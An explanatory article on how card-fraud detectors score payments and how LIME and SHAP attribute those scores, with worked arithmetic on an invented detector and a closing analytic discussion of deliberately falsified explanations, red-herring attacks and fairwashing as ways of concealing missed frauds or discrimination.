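# Manipulated LIME and SHAP explanations and the concealment of fraud in financial detection systems

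## How a fraud detector's score and explanation are used

Banks and payment companies use machine-learning models called fraud detectors to estimate how likely each transaction is to be fraudulent. A detector takes a list of facts about the transaction (its features) and returns one number, the score. Many detectors combine their features in so many ways that nobody can tell from the model itself why it gave a particular score, so firms often run a second program to produce an explanation. Two widely used methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Both give each feature an attribution, a positive or negative number representing its contribution to the score, and the reader sees a short list of features with their attributions.

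The explanation is computed separately from the score, so someone with the right access could in principle alter one without changing the other. A fraudulent payment might then come with reasons that make it look ordinary. Whether this could hide a fraud from a bank depends partly on the technical details of LIME and SHAP, and also on who looks at the explanation, when, and what else that person knows by then.

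### From payment to outcome label

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe the process in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, based on the system of a company that took part in the research. Suppose a thief orders a television with someone else's card details. The request first has to pass the terminal's checks on card status, balance, spending limit and number of attempts. It then has to pass blocking rules, which are short if-then statements that investigators write by hand, such as one that refuses any internet purchase from an unsecured website. Both sets of checks have to run almost instantly and can use only the information that arrives with the request. If the payment passes, the bank authorises it.

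In this design the fraud detector runs only after authorisation. The system looks up the cardholder's history and supplements the raw features (merchant, amount, date and time) with aggregated ones, such as average weekly spending, the number of payments that day and the location of the last purchases. The detector scores this enriched record alongside a second set of hand-written rules. The payment has already gone through, so a high score mainly helps the bank block the card before the thief uses it again. Some systems also run a model earlier. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes a check during the payment itself, which has about a hundred milliseconds, uses raw transaction data and leaves a large share of frauds to a slower check afterwards.

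Real detectors have dozens or hundreds of features, but an invented detector with two yes/no features is enough to show the arithmetic. Feature D is "yes" if the payment comes from a device the cardholder has not used before, and feature A is "yes" if the amount is large. The bank blocks a transaction or sends it for review if its score is above a threshold of 0.5.

| New device (D) | Large amount (A) | Score | Result |
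|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.05 | no alert |
| yes | no | 0.15 | no alert |
| no | yes | 0.20 | no alert |
| yes | yes | 0.90 | alert |

Neither feature alone brings a payment near the threshold. D adds 0.10 and A adds 0.15, so adding both to the lowest score would give 0.30. The detector returns 0.90 because the combination adds another 0.60. Banks want a machine-learning model to detect such combinations on a larger scale. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect it to find patterns across several features at once, including patterns beyond the investigators' own experience.

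The thief orders the television from his own laptop, so the payment has both features and scores 0.90. It becomes an alert, a transaction that goes to a human analyst because its score passed the threshold. If he had bought a cheap gift voucher from the same laptop, the payment would have scored 0.15 and would not have gone to an analyst.

A single fixed threshold is a simplification. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues model the alerts as the day's riskiest transactions, up to the number investigators have time to check, and *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) likewise assumes a small, fixed number of alerts a day. The effective threshold then depends on the number of risky payments and the size of the team. Institutions also tend to use more than one cut-off, according to Deng (2026) in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, approving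 payments with low scores, sending ambiguous ones to an analyst and automatically blocking those with the highest scores.

The analyst opens the alert in a case management tool, which shows the transaction's details and score and, if the bank has added one, an explanation. According to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, the analyst then telephones the cardholder. The cardholder's answer is evidence that does not depend on the model or its explanation. If the cardholder did not make the payment, the analyst labels it fraudulent, blocks the card and usually checks the card's other recent payments too. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a guide for practitioners, adds that some recent systems skip the analyst for very high scores and ask the cardholder directly, for example by text message.

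When a payment raises no alert, evidence comes later or never. The cardholder may notice an unfamiliar charge on a statement and dispute it. If nobody disputes the payment within a set period (Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give one month as an example), the bank treats it as genuine by default. Banks use these later findings, called outcome labels, to retrain the detector. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the interval between the decision and the label the "blind period". This period can be long even for cards the bank catches. On a working detection system, Nguyen and colleagues found that the bank had blocked only about 1% of the fraudulent cards within an hour of the first fraud and about 30% within a day, while a large majority took up to a week or ten days. Some frauds went unsuspected until cardholders reported them weeks after the payment.

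Practice at other firms may differ. Both research groups include a co-author from the payment company Worldline, and the handbook's description draws on the work of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues.

### Counting the detector's errors

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 payments, 1,000 are fraudulent. This 0.1% rate is slightly below the roughly 0.2% that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found in European online card payments.

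| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 1,200 | 997,800 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 200 fraudulent payments without an alert are missed frauds (false negatives). The 1,200 genuine payments sent to an analyst are false alarms (false positives). Recall is the share of all frauds that the detector caught, 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that were frauds, 800 out of 2,000, or 40%.

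Accuracy, the share of all payments that the detector classified correctly, is a poor guide here. This detector makes 1,400 errors and is 99.86% accurate. A detector that never raised an alert would catch no fraud, yet it would make only 1,000 errors and be 99.90% accurate. Researchers still often use the measure. In *Explainable AI in Insider Financial Fraud Detection Models*, Ofori, Brown-Acquaye and colleagues reviewed 107 studies and found that 48 used accuracy, more than used any other measure.

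Raising a detector's recall tends to lower its precision. If the bank lowered the invented detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.18, every large payment would trigger an alert. The bank would catch frauds whose only warning sign is a large amount, but its analysts would also spend much of their time calling customers about legitimate purchases, such as furniture. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues put precision first because investigators who get too many false alarms might start to ignore alerts.

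A fraud detector's score can rank payments well by risk and still overstate the probability of fraud. Because frauds are so rare, developers often train detectors on samples with equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did. A payment that scores 0.90 may therefore have less than a 90% chance of being fraudulent, and a precision of 40% among high-scoring payments is consistent with such scores.

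The table also includes the true number of missed frauds, which no bank knows. A bank learns of a missed fraud when a cardholder complains. If cardholders disputed 150 of the 200 missed frauds and overlooked the other 50, the bank would count 950 frauds in total and calculate its recall as 84%. The 50 overlooked payments would then be labelled as genuine in the next round of training. Banks know even less about recent payments, because some labels are still to come. Deng proves that, without some assumption about those labels, the same records are compatible with all the payments that the system currently approves being genuine, and with all of them being fraudulent.

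### Who reads an explanation, and when

Most writing on the subject has the alert analyst in mind as the explanation's reader. The analyst sees one explanation at a time, minutes or days after the payment, and must decide whether to clear the transaction or act on it. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, suspect that LIME and SHAP output may be clear to data scientists but less clear to analysts.

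The model developer is one such data scientist, who reads explanations in bulk while building the detector and again when its performance drops or customers' habits change. Some developers work for outside suppliers rather than the bank. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provide 39% of the AI systems in use at the UK financial firms surveyed, and 53% of those the firms rate as highly material. These figures cover all uses of AI, including fraud detection.

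A validator from a part of the bank that did not build the model examines it before it goes live and at intervals afterwards. Explanations can help show whether the detector relies on sensible features, but how much weight they should carry is disputed. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records discussions with regulated firms in late 2025. Participants doubted that validators could keep relying on an understanding of a model's inner workings as models grew more complex, and several wanted more emphasis on testing and on monitoring outcomes.

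Auditors come later still and work from records, either a sample of past decisions or the file on one contested case. Financial supervisors are even further removed from individual decisions. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, has made AI a topic of its 2026 discussions with firms, as Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* notes. In these discussions, a supervisor is more likely to see a bank's account of how it explains its models than the explanation of any one payment.

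The analyst works from alerts, but in the invented count 998,000 payments raise none, including all 200 missed frauds. Normally nobody reads the explanation of such a payment, and the bank may never have computed one. Psychoula and colleagues needed about 5 seconds to explain one score of a gradient-boosting model (a model that adds up many small decision trees) with LIME, and about two minutes with SHAP, using 600 reference transactions. At 5 seconds each, one machine would take less than three hours to explain the 2,000 alerts and about two months to explain all million payments. Faster versions of SHAP exist for tree models, and a bank that uses one could store an explanation for every payment, but it would still have no one to read them.

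The explanation for a payment that scores below the threshold is read if someone samples, disputes or audits the payment. Random sampling is unlikely to find missed frauds, because they make up only about one in 5,000 of the payments without an alert. A check of 500 such payments has roughly a 10% chance of including at least one. Deng would still have banks audit automated decisions at random, because no other routine evidence represents the payments that the system let through, but this gives analysts much more work. In simulations on three public datasets, which made the favourable assumption that fraud patterns stay constant, the scheme left analysts with between 24% and 46% of all cases, compared with 0.2% in the invented count.

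A cardholder's dispute is a far more efficient way to find a fraudulent payment that the detector missed. The reviewer who opens the file already has strong reason to think the payment was fraudulent, and wants to know why the detector let it through.

### Models and explanation methods in use

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reports a survey of 118 UK financial firms. A third of the firms used AI to detect fraud, and a further 31% expected to within three years. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32% of all reported uses. Of the firms that used AI, 81% applied some explanation method: 72% used feature importance, which ranks features for the model as a whole, and 64% used SHAP. LIME was not among the two most common methods. The figures for models and explanation methods cover every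 use of AI, from insurance pricing to office software. Many fraud teams probably use SHAP with tree-based models, but the survey doesn't establish this.

A newer survey, released in October 2026, had 196 respondents. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed, which makes comparison with 2024 risky.

Researchers show a similar preference. Of the 107 studies that Ofori and colleagues reviewed, 34 used SHAP, 15 used LIME and 16 used attention mechanisms, which are parts of certain neural networks whose weights can serve as an explanation. SHAP was the usual choice for card and banking fraud. These counts describe published research, and many of the studies use anonymised or synthetic data.

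Direct comparisons of LIME and SHAP on fraud models come only from research datasets. Psychoula and colleagues tested eight models on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset from a 2019 competition, and compared the methods on a single transaction. On average, SHAP's ranking of features was closer to that of a simple, transparent model used as a benchmark. LIME was much faster with the more complex models, but its explanations matched the model's predictions less closely where many features were categories, such as card type. In *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques*, Mendes de Lima and Pisani (2026) used five types of model and three datasets, one of them synthetic. They also found SHAP better, and LIME faster once its initial set-up was complete.

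Neither comparison took place inside a bank, and the data would have made a realistic trial difficult. One of the three datasets in the later study contains 284,807 real card payments from September 2013, of which 492 were frauds. To protect cardholders, its publishers replaced 28 of the 30 features with mathematical combinations of the originals, labelled V1 to V28. An explanation of a score might therefore list V14 as the main reason for suspicion, which an analyst could not check with the cardholder.

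## How LIME and SHAP explain a score

LIME and SHAP both explain a payment's score by comparing it with the detector's scores for copies of the payment that have some features altered. Each method then condenses the results into one attribution per feature. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 published methods that simulate the removal of features in this way. LIME and SHAP alter the payment and condense the scores differently, so they can give different attributions for the same score.

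### LIME's simple model of the detector

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. A short list of features may be enough to describe how even a very complicated detector behaves on payments that closely resemble the one in question. LIME fits a simple model to the detector's scores for such payments and reports that model's coefficients.

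*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard LIME software handles tables of data, the usual format for transactions. The software first splits the range of each numerical feature into four bins, each containing a quarter of the training data. An amount of £900 might then become "in the top quarter of amounts". Next, it creates synthetic transactions, 5,000 by default, to query the detector. For each feature, it picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value from within it. This step differs slightly for categorical features, such as card type.

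The software draws each feature separately, so it ignores correlations between features in the real data. A synthetic transaction might combine a very high weekly spend with almost no payments that week.

The detector scores all the synthetic transactions. LIME then rewrites each one as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every feature whose value is in the same bin as the real payment's. Transactions with more ones are closer to the real payment and get larger weights. LIME fits a linear model to predict the scores from the ones and zeros, and errors on transactions with larger weights count for more. Each coefficient in this model is a feature's attribution, which estimates how much the score rises when that feature matches the real payment.

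Ribeiro and colleagues express the last step as a minimisation problem. With the squared error that they use, it is:

ξ(x) = the model g that minimises  Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the synthetic transactions, and the symbols have these meanings:

- x is the payment, and ξ(x) is its explanation.
- f is the fraud detector, and f(z) is its score for the synthetic transaction z.
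- z′ is the same synthetic transaction rewritten as ones and zeros.
- g is a candidate simple model, and g(z′) is its prediction of the score. Here g is an intercept plus the coefficients of all the features that have a 1.
- π(z) is the weight of the synthetic transaction, which shrinks as z gets further from x.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which grows with the number of features that g uses.

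The first part of the expression measures how badly the simple model reproduces the detector's scores near the payment. The penalty keeps the explanation short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues set a strict limit on the number of features the simple model can use. Their program first selects that many features with a standard statistical shortcut and then calculates the coefficients. In 2016, the program could explain a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 synthetic records.

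The weights may make the explanation only weakly local. Suppose a detector has 24 numerical features. (Psychoula and colleagues kept 24 of the 433 features in their dataset, though many of theirs were categorical.) A synthetic transaction has a one in four chance of falling in the same bin as the payment on any one feature, so on average it matches the payment on 6 features and differs on 18. Under the default settings, most of the weights would lie between roughly a half and two-thirds, where 1 is the weight of a record that matches on every feature. The fit would therefore treat most of the synthetic transactions almost alike. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) similarly notes that LIME's default sampling covers something closer to the whole range of the data than to a neighbourhood, and that only the weights give more influence to samples near the payment.

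Binning also makes LIME's result depend only on which bin each of the payment's values falls into, as Garreau and von Luxburg show. If £900 and £9,000 both fall in the top quarter of amounts, otherwise identical payments of these amounts get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the detector scores them very differently. The variation arises because each run creates new synthetic transactions. Garreau and von Luxburg usually ran LIME 100 times on the same example and plotted the spread. They also prove that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of synthetic transactions grows.

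A stable explanation can still describe the detector poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the example, a linear explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not correctly identify what drove the score. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the synthetic records and showing the user the result.

### SHAP and the Shapley value

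SHAP relies on a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. A member's contribution can depend on who else is in the group. If members join one at a time and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the group's earnings, the payments depend on the order of arrival. Shapley therefore averaged each member's payment over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to machine-learning models under the name SHAP. The features replace the members, and the model's output replaces the earnings.

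The attribution of feature i, written φᵢ, is:

φᵢ = Σ  [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features. S is a set of features that does not include i, |S| is the number of features in it, and the sum runs over every such set. The value v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in the score when feature i is added. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 is the number of orders in which three features can be added. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which the features in S are added first and feature i comes next.

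The formula requires a score for a payment with some features absent, but most detectors can't score a payment with blanks in it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common ways to fill the blanks. The simplest is to use the values from one reference payment. Another is to use many reference payments, known as background data, and average the scores that result from filling the blanks with each one's values. The third is to average only over payments that share the values of the features still present. For example, if the payment is known to come from a new device but its amount is absent, this method uses only amounts that people spend from new devices.

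Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the third approach, which is hard to carry out because few or no past transactions may match a payment on many features at once. They therefore proposed an approximation that treats the features as independent, which means filling the gaps from background data. According to Covert and colleagues, this became the default behaviour of the SHAP software.

Someone then has to choose the background data, and the attributions can change with that choice. Psychoula and colleagues point out that image researchers often use an all-black image as their reference, and that fraud detection has no universal equivalent.

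Whatever the background, the attributions obey a sum rule:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = f(x) − the average score of the background data

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. It holds because, whatever order the features are added in, the score starts at the background average and ends at the payment's actual score, so the changes along the way must add up to the difference. Averaging over all the orders leaves that total unchanged.

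### The television payment worked through

In the invented detector, the thief's television order has a new device (D) and a large amount (A), and scores 0.90. The reference payment has neither feature and scores 0.05. The two features can be added to the reference in only two sequences, D then A or A then D.

| Order of arrival | Contribution of D | Contribution of A |
|---|---|---|
| D, then A | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 |
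| A, then D | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Average (SHAP attribution) | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The two attributions sum to 0.85, which is 0.90 minus 0.05. Each is what the feature adds by itself (0.10 for D and 0.15 for A) plus half of the extra 0.60 that the detector adds for the combination. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gives a more extreme example, a function that returns 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature gets an attribution of one half.

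The equal split loses some information. A different detector might add 0.40 for a new device and 0.45 for a large amount, without treating the combination specially. It would give the television order the same score and the same SHAP explanation, but it would score the cheap gift voucher from the new laptop at 0.45, where the invented detector gives 0.15. An analyst can't tell from the explanation of one payment which of the two detectors the bank is running.

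*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) offers a fuller explanation that separates each feature's own effect from its effects in pairs with other features. For the television order, it would list 0.10 for D, 0.15 for A and 0.60 for the pair. This makes the explanation longer, because 24 features form 276 pairs.

Another way to divide the credit is to assign each feature the drop in the score when the payment loses that feature alone, which gives D 0.70 and A 0.75. Those figures sum to 1.45, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Lundberg and Lee argue that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution that satisfies the sum rule, gives absent features zero, and is consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. Sarpong and Commey point out that the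 proof applies only once someone has decided what an absent feature means, and that different decisions lead to different Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit the way SHAP does. They recruited participants online and described a sickness score, which was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. The participants divided the score of a patient with both symptoms between the fever and the cough. The most common answer was much closer to SHAP's than to LIME's. The test had only 30 participants and a model with two inputs, so it is weak evidence of how analysts would understand an explanation of a real detector.

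### The same coefficients from a LIME-style fit

LIME would explain the television order by fitting a linear model to the detector's scores. With two yes/no features, there are only four possible payments. If all four get equal weight and there is no complexity penalty, the best-fitting model has coefficients of 0.40 for D and 0.45 for A, and an intercept of −0.10. These coefficients equal the SHAP attributions, but the two explanations imply different scores.

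| Payment | Detector's score | LIME-style fit | 0.05 plus SHAP attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| D only | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A only | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

For the television order, the fitted score is −0.10 + 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.75, which misses the true score by 0.15. The other three fitted scores are also off by 0.15, because a linear model cannot represent the extra 0.60 for the combination and least squares spreads the error evenly. The fitted model predicts a negative score for the payment with neither feature.

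SHAP has to match the detector's score exactly for the reference payment and the payment being explained, so all of its error falls on the two payments in between, at 0.30 each. Its total squared error across the four scores is twice that of the LIME-style fit, which makes it a worse summary of them. But the analyst wants to understand one particular score, and SHAP accounts for that score's full difference from the reference, while the LIME-style fit leaves some of it out.

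The coefficients match because the example has only two features. Covert and colleagues prove that an equal-weight fit always produces the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's contributions over all sets of the other features. The Shapley value instead averages them over all orders in which the features can be added. The two averages are identical with two features but can differ with three or more. If the detector added its extra 0.60 only when a third feature was also present, SHAP would give each of the three features 0.20. The equal-weight fit would give each 0.15 and leave the remaining 0.15 out of their coefficients.

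Actual LIME gives more weight to closer records. Suppose a record's weight halves with each feature that differs from the television order. The four payments then have weights of 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and the fit gives coefficients of 0.50 for D and 0.55 for A, with a fitted score of 0.83. The fit has improved at the television order, but the coefficients now sum to 1.05, further from the 0.85 difference between that order's score and the reference score. If the weights fell so steeply that only the closest records mattered, the coefficients would approach 0.70 and 0.75.

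Equal weights are still a reasonable substitute for the default settings. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compares the calculation that turns scores into LIME coefficients with the equal-weight version. At the default settings, the two have similar norms, which means that a change in the scores can affect the coefficients about as strongly in both. The coefficients for a particular payment may still differ.

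### Kernel SHAP

Calculating exact Shapley values from the formula takes too long for most detectors. Each additional feature doubles the number of feature sets, so 24 features form almost 17 million. If 600 background transactions supply values for the features left out of each set, a single explanation would require about 10 billion scores. Sarpong and Commey consider the direct calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

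Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper as SHAP, estimates Shapley values by solving a fitting problem much like LIME's. It creates synthetic transactions by keeping some of the payment's features and filling in the rest from the background data, then fits a weighted linear model to their scores. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make the model's coefficients equal the Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that several known ways of dividing credit solve the same fitting problem with different weights.

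Kernel SHAP's weights fall and then rise again as a synthetic transaction keeps fewer of the payment's features. With four features, a synthetic transaction that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and one that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. The cases that keep all or none of the features have infinite weight, so in practice the linear model must reproduce their scores exactly, which enforces the sum rule. In the television example, this requirement fixes the intercept at 0.05 and the sum of the coefficients at 0.85. The two remaining payments then determine how D and A share the 0.85.

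Kernel SHAP works with any kind of detector because it needs only the detector's scores. It usually samples only some of the possible sets, so its results are estimates and can vary between runs. A larger background also makes it slower. Psychoula and colleagues needed two minutes to explain one gradient-boosting score with SHAP using 600 background transactions, and about four minutes using 4,000. They probably used Kernel SHAP or something similar, because they chose methods that treat the model as a black box.

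### The two variants of Tree SHAP

Fraud detectors are often ensembles of decision trees, such as gradient-boosting models, whose structure makes Shapley values much easier to calculate. A decision tree is a series of yes/no splits, each on one feature, that leads to a final value. Lundberg and colleagues developed Tree SHAP, which calculates Shapley values from the splits without running the model separately on every set of features. The results are exact and do not vary between runs.

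Tree SHAP greatly reduces the computation needed. Psychoula and colleagues' gradient-boosting model had 100 trees with up to 12 levels of splits. Explaining one of its scores with Tree SHAP would take on the order of 60 million elementary steps, according to the running-time formula that Sarpong and Commey give. Running the same trees on all 17 million possible subsets of the 24 features would take about 20 billion steps, even with a single reference payment. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that methods that query the model from outside would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain the model's predictions for a dataset of kidney patients.

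Tree SHAP has two variants, which treat absent features differently. The interventional variant fills in their values from background data, as Kernel SHAP does. The path-dependent variant doesn't need background data. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the number of training transactions that went that way. According to the SHAP documentation, the model file already contains these counts.

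Suppose the invented detector is a single tree that splits first on the device and then on the amount. Its developers trained it on 1,000 payments, deliberately including many frauds. Of these, 500 had neither a new device nor a large amount, 200 had only a new device, 100 had only a large amount and 200 had both. Their average score is 0.255. If the interventional variant uses the same payments as its background data, the two variants give the following values for the television order.

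| | Interventional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither feature present | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Score with only D present | 0.375 | 0.525 |
| Score with only A present | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Score with both present | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Attribution of D | 0.270 | 0.345 |
| Attribution of A | 0.375 | 0.300 |

Both pairs of attributions sum to 0.645, which is 0.900 minus 0.255, so both obey the sum rule. But the interventional variant ranks the large amount first, while the path-dependent variant ranks the new device first. The difference comes from the row with only D present, where the amount is missing. The interventional variant fills in the amount using all 1,000 payments, of which 30% were large, while the path-dependent variant uses only those in the new-device branch, of which 50% were large. The variants disagree because large amounts and new devices tend to occur together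 in this training data.

The path-dependent result also depends on the order of the splits. If the tree split first on the amount and then on the device, it would give every payment the same score as before, but the path-dependent attributions would change to about 0.18 for D and 0.47 for A. The interventional attributions would stay the same. Covert and colleagues accordingly describe the path-dependent calculation as similar but not identical to the conditional average in Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP.

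A bank may not have deliberately chosen its variant. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues described the path-dependent calculation as the default. Laberge and Pequignot report that by 2022 the software used the interventional variant whenever the user supplied a reference dataset. SHAP's current documentation lists a default setting, "auto", alongside the two named variants. Two teams could both report "SHAP values" for the same score but mean different quantities.

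The same documentation shows that Tree SHAP explains a model's "raw" output by default. For many gradient-boosting classifiers, this is the logarithm of the odds rather than a probability. On that scale, the television order's attributions would be 2.40 for D and 2.74 for A, measured against the original reference payment with neither feature. The calculation is correct, but it would confuse an analyst who expected the attributions to add up to a score between 0 and 1.

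### Correct scores and causes of fraud

LIME and SHAP describe how a detector responds to features, and their calculations do not use the outcome label. Suppose a cardholder buys a new laptop and uses it to order an expensive television. The payment has both features, so it scores 0.90 and gets the same attributions as the thief's payment, 0.40 and 0.45. The explanation is as accurate as it was for the thief's payment, but the alert is a false alarm. All 1,200 false alarms in the invented count could have had correctly calculated explanations.

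An explanation can also be accurate when the detector misses a fraud. The thief's gift voucher scored 0.15. Compared with the same reference payment, SHAP attributes 0.10 of that score to the new device and nothing to the amount. This correctly explains why the detector let the fraudulent payment through, but it looks like the explanation of a harmless payment.

Covert and colleagues describe a variant called LossSHAP, which divides up the model's error on a prediction instead of the prediction itself. Because it requires the outcome label, a bank could use it to study past mistakes, but not to decide what to do with a payment whose status it doesn't yet know.

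An explanation can still help a person notice that a model relies on irrelevant information. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers used their own knowledge of the subject, not LIME, to judge that this reliance was a mistake.

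The attributions also do not identify what caused a fraud. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading them as causal effects, which is valid only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that real data satisfy even less often. An attribution of 0.40 for the new device means the device accounts for 0.40 of the difference between this score and the reference score. The fraud happened because a thief obtained someone's card details, and the new device is only a sign of that. If he had placed the order from the cardholder's own computer, the score would have dropped to 0.20, but the payment would still have been fraudulent.

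## What it means to conceal a misclassification

Concealment means deliberately altering an explanation so that its reader does not discover a misclassification or its cause. The misclassification is usually a missed fraud. Suppose a cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment that the system failed to flag. A faithful explanation would show the bank's reviewer which features kept the fraud score low. If someone has deliberately altered the explanation to show different features, and the reviewer closes the file without finding the real ones, the alteration has concealed the cause of the error.

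A deliberately false explanation does not always hide an error. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) lists protecting intellectual property among the reasons a company might distort its explanations. A bank might similarly distort the explanations it gives to customers so that thieves cannot learn what triggers an alert. Those explanations would be unfaithful, but the decisions behind them could all be correct.

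### Evasion, unstable explanations and forged displays

A thief needs a low fraud score, and he can try to get one by changing the payment, which is called evasion. If he had ordered the television from the cardholder's own computer, he would have avoided an alert without having to manipulate the explanation.

Baniecki and Biecek (2023) make a similar distinction in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, a survey of more than 50 papers. The best-known attack on machine-learning models makes a small change to the input to change the prediction. Attacks on explanations usually change the explanation and leave the prediction roughly as it was. Of the ten common attacks on explanations in the survey, only two involve a changed prediction. One of them, the "red herring", also produces a false explanation to hide that change.

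The red herring is the closest published counterpart to disguising a missed fraud. According to the survey, it was originally tested on neural networks that classify small photographs and pictures of traffic signs, which is weak evidence of how it would work on tables of payments and tree-based detectors. The other attacks the survey lists were tested on data about credit applicants, criminal records and heart patients, among others, but none of the datasets it names consists of card payments.

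Explanations also go wrong without anyone intending it. LIME's attributions vary from run to run, and the two variants of Tree SHAP gave opposite rankings of the television order's features. Either problem could accidentally cause an analyst to overlook something important.

The attributions alone do not show whether a misleading result was an accident. Schneider and colleagues describe a grey area where one person might call an explanation deceptive and another might call it inaccurate or simplified. A developer who chooses one Tree SHAP variant over another because it makes an awkward feature look less important falls in this area, since both variants are legitimate calculations. To call it concealment, an investigator would need evidence of the developer's reasons, such as emails or an earlier draft of the validation report.

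The crudest way to mislead an analyst is to replace the text on her screen. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan to someone she dislikes, claims that an AI model recommended the refusal and makes up an explanation. This kind of deception falsifies a record and doesn't depend on how LIME or SHAP works. Anyone who ran the real explanation program on the same payment and model would get a different answer from the one on the screen. The problem is harder when the program itself produces the false attributions, because running it again would reproduce them.

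### Hiding discrimination

Separate research concerns fairwashing, which hides discrimination. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the use of a fairer model to explain an unfair one. In their experiments, the explanation is a second, simpler model that gives the same answers as the original for most people but treats two groups more equally. Two of their four measures of unfairness are the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions and the difference between their false positive rates.

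A detector can discriminate without misclassifying the payment in front of the analyst. Suppose it raises false alarms twice as often for customers under 25 as for everyone else. Flagging the thief's television order would still be correct, whatever the cardholder's age. Another detector could miss frauds at the same rate in every age group, which would leave errors to conceal but no discrimination. An auditor has to compare many decisions to find discrimination, while a single dispute can reveal a missed fraud.

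Results on fairwashing therefore don't carry over directly to fraud. One of the four datasets Aïvodji and colleagues used covers 29,986 credit card users in Taiwan, and the models predicted who would default. Explanation models with less than half the original unfairness still matched more than 90% of the original models' predictions. But the original models had little unfairness to hide, since the gaps between men and women ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 on the researchers' measures. On criminal records from Florida, where the gaps between racial groups ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, the explanation models matched more than 81% of predictions.

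The share of matching predictions would also be a poor measure in fraud detection. In the invented example of a million payments, 998,000 raise no alert, so an explanation model that never predicted an alert would match the detector on 99.8% of payments but explain none of the 2,000 alerts.

### Right or wrong decisions, faithful or false explanations

A detector's decision can be right or wrong, and its explanation can be faithful or false. The examples below use the invented detector, where D means a new device and A means a large amount.

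| | Faithful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | The thief's television order raises an alert. SHAP gives D 0.40 and A 0.45. | The television order raises an alert. The explanation gives most of the score to a feature that had no effect on it. |
| Wrong decision | The thief's gift voucher raises no alert. SHAP gives D 0.10. | A fraudulent payment raises no alert. The explanation omits the feature that kept its score low. |

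Concealing a misclassification requires a wrong decision and an explanation that someone deliberately made false. The gift voucher doesn't qualify because its explanation is faithful.

The analyst usually lacks the information needed to place a payment in this table. She needs the outcome label to know whether the decision was right, and a faithful explanation to compare with the one on her screen.

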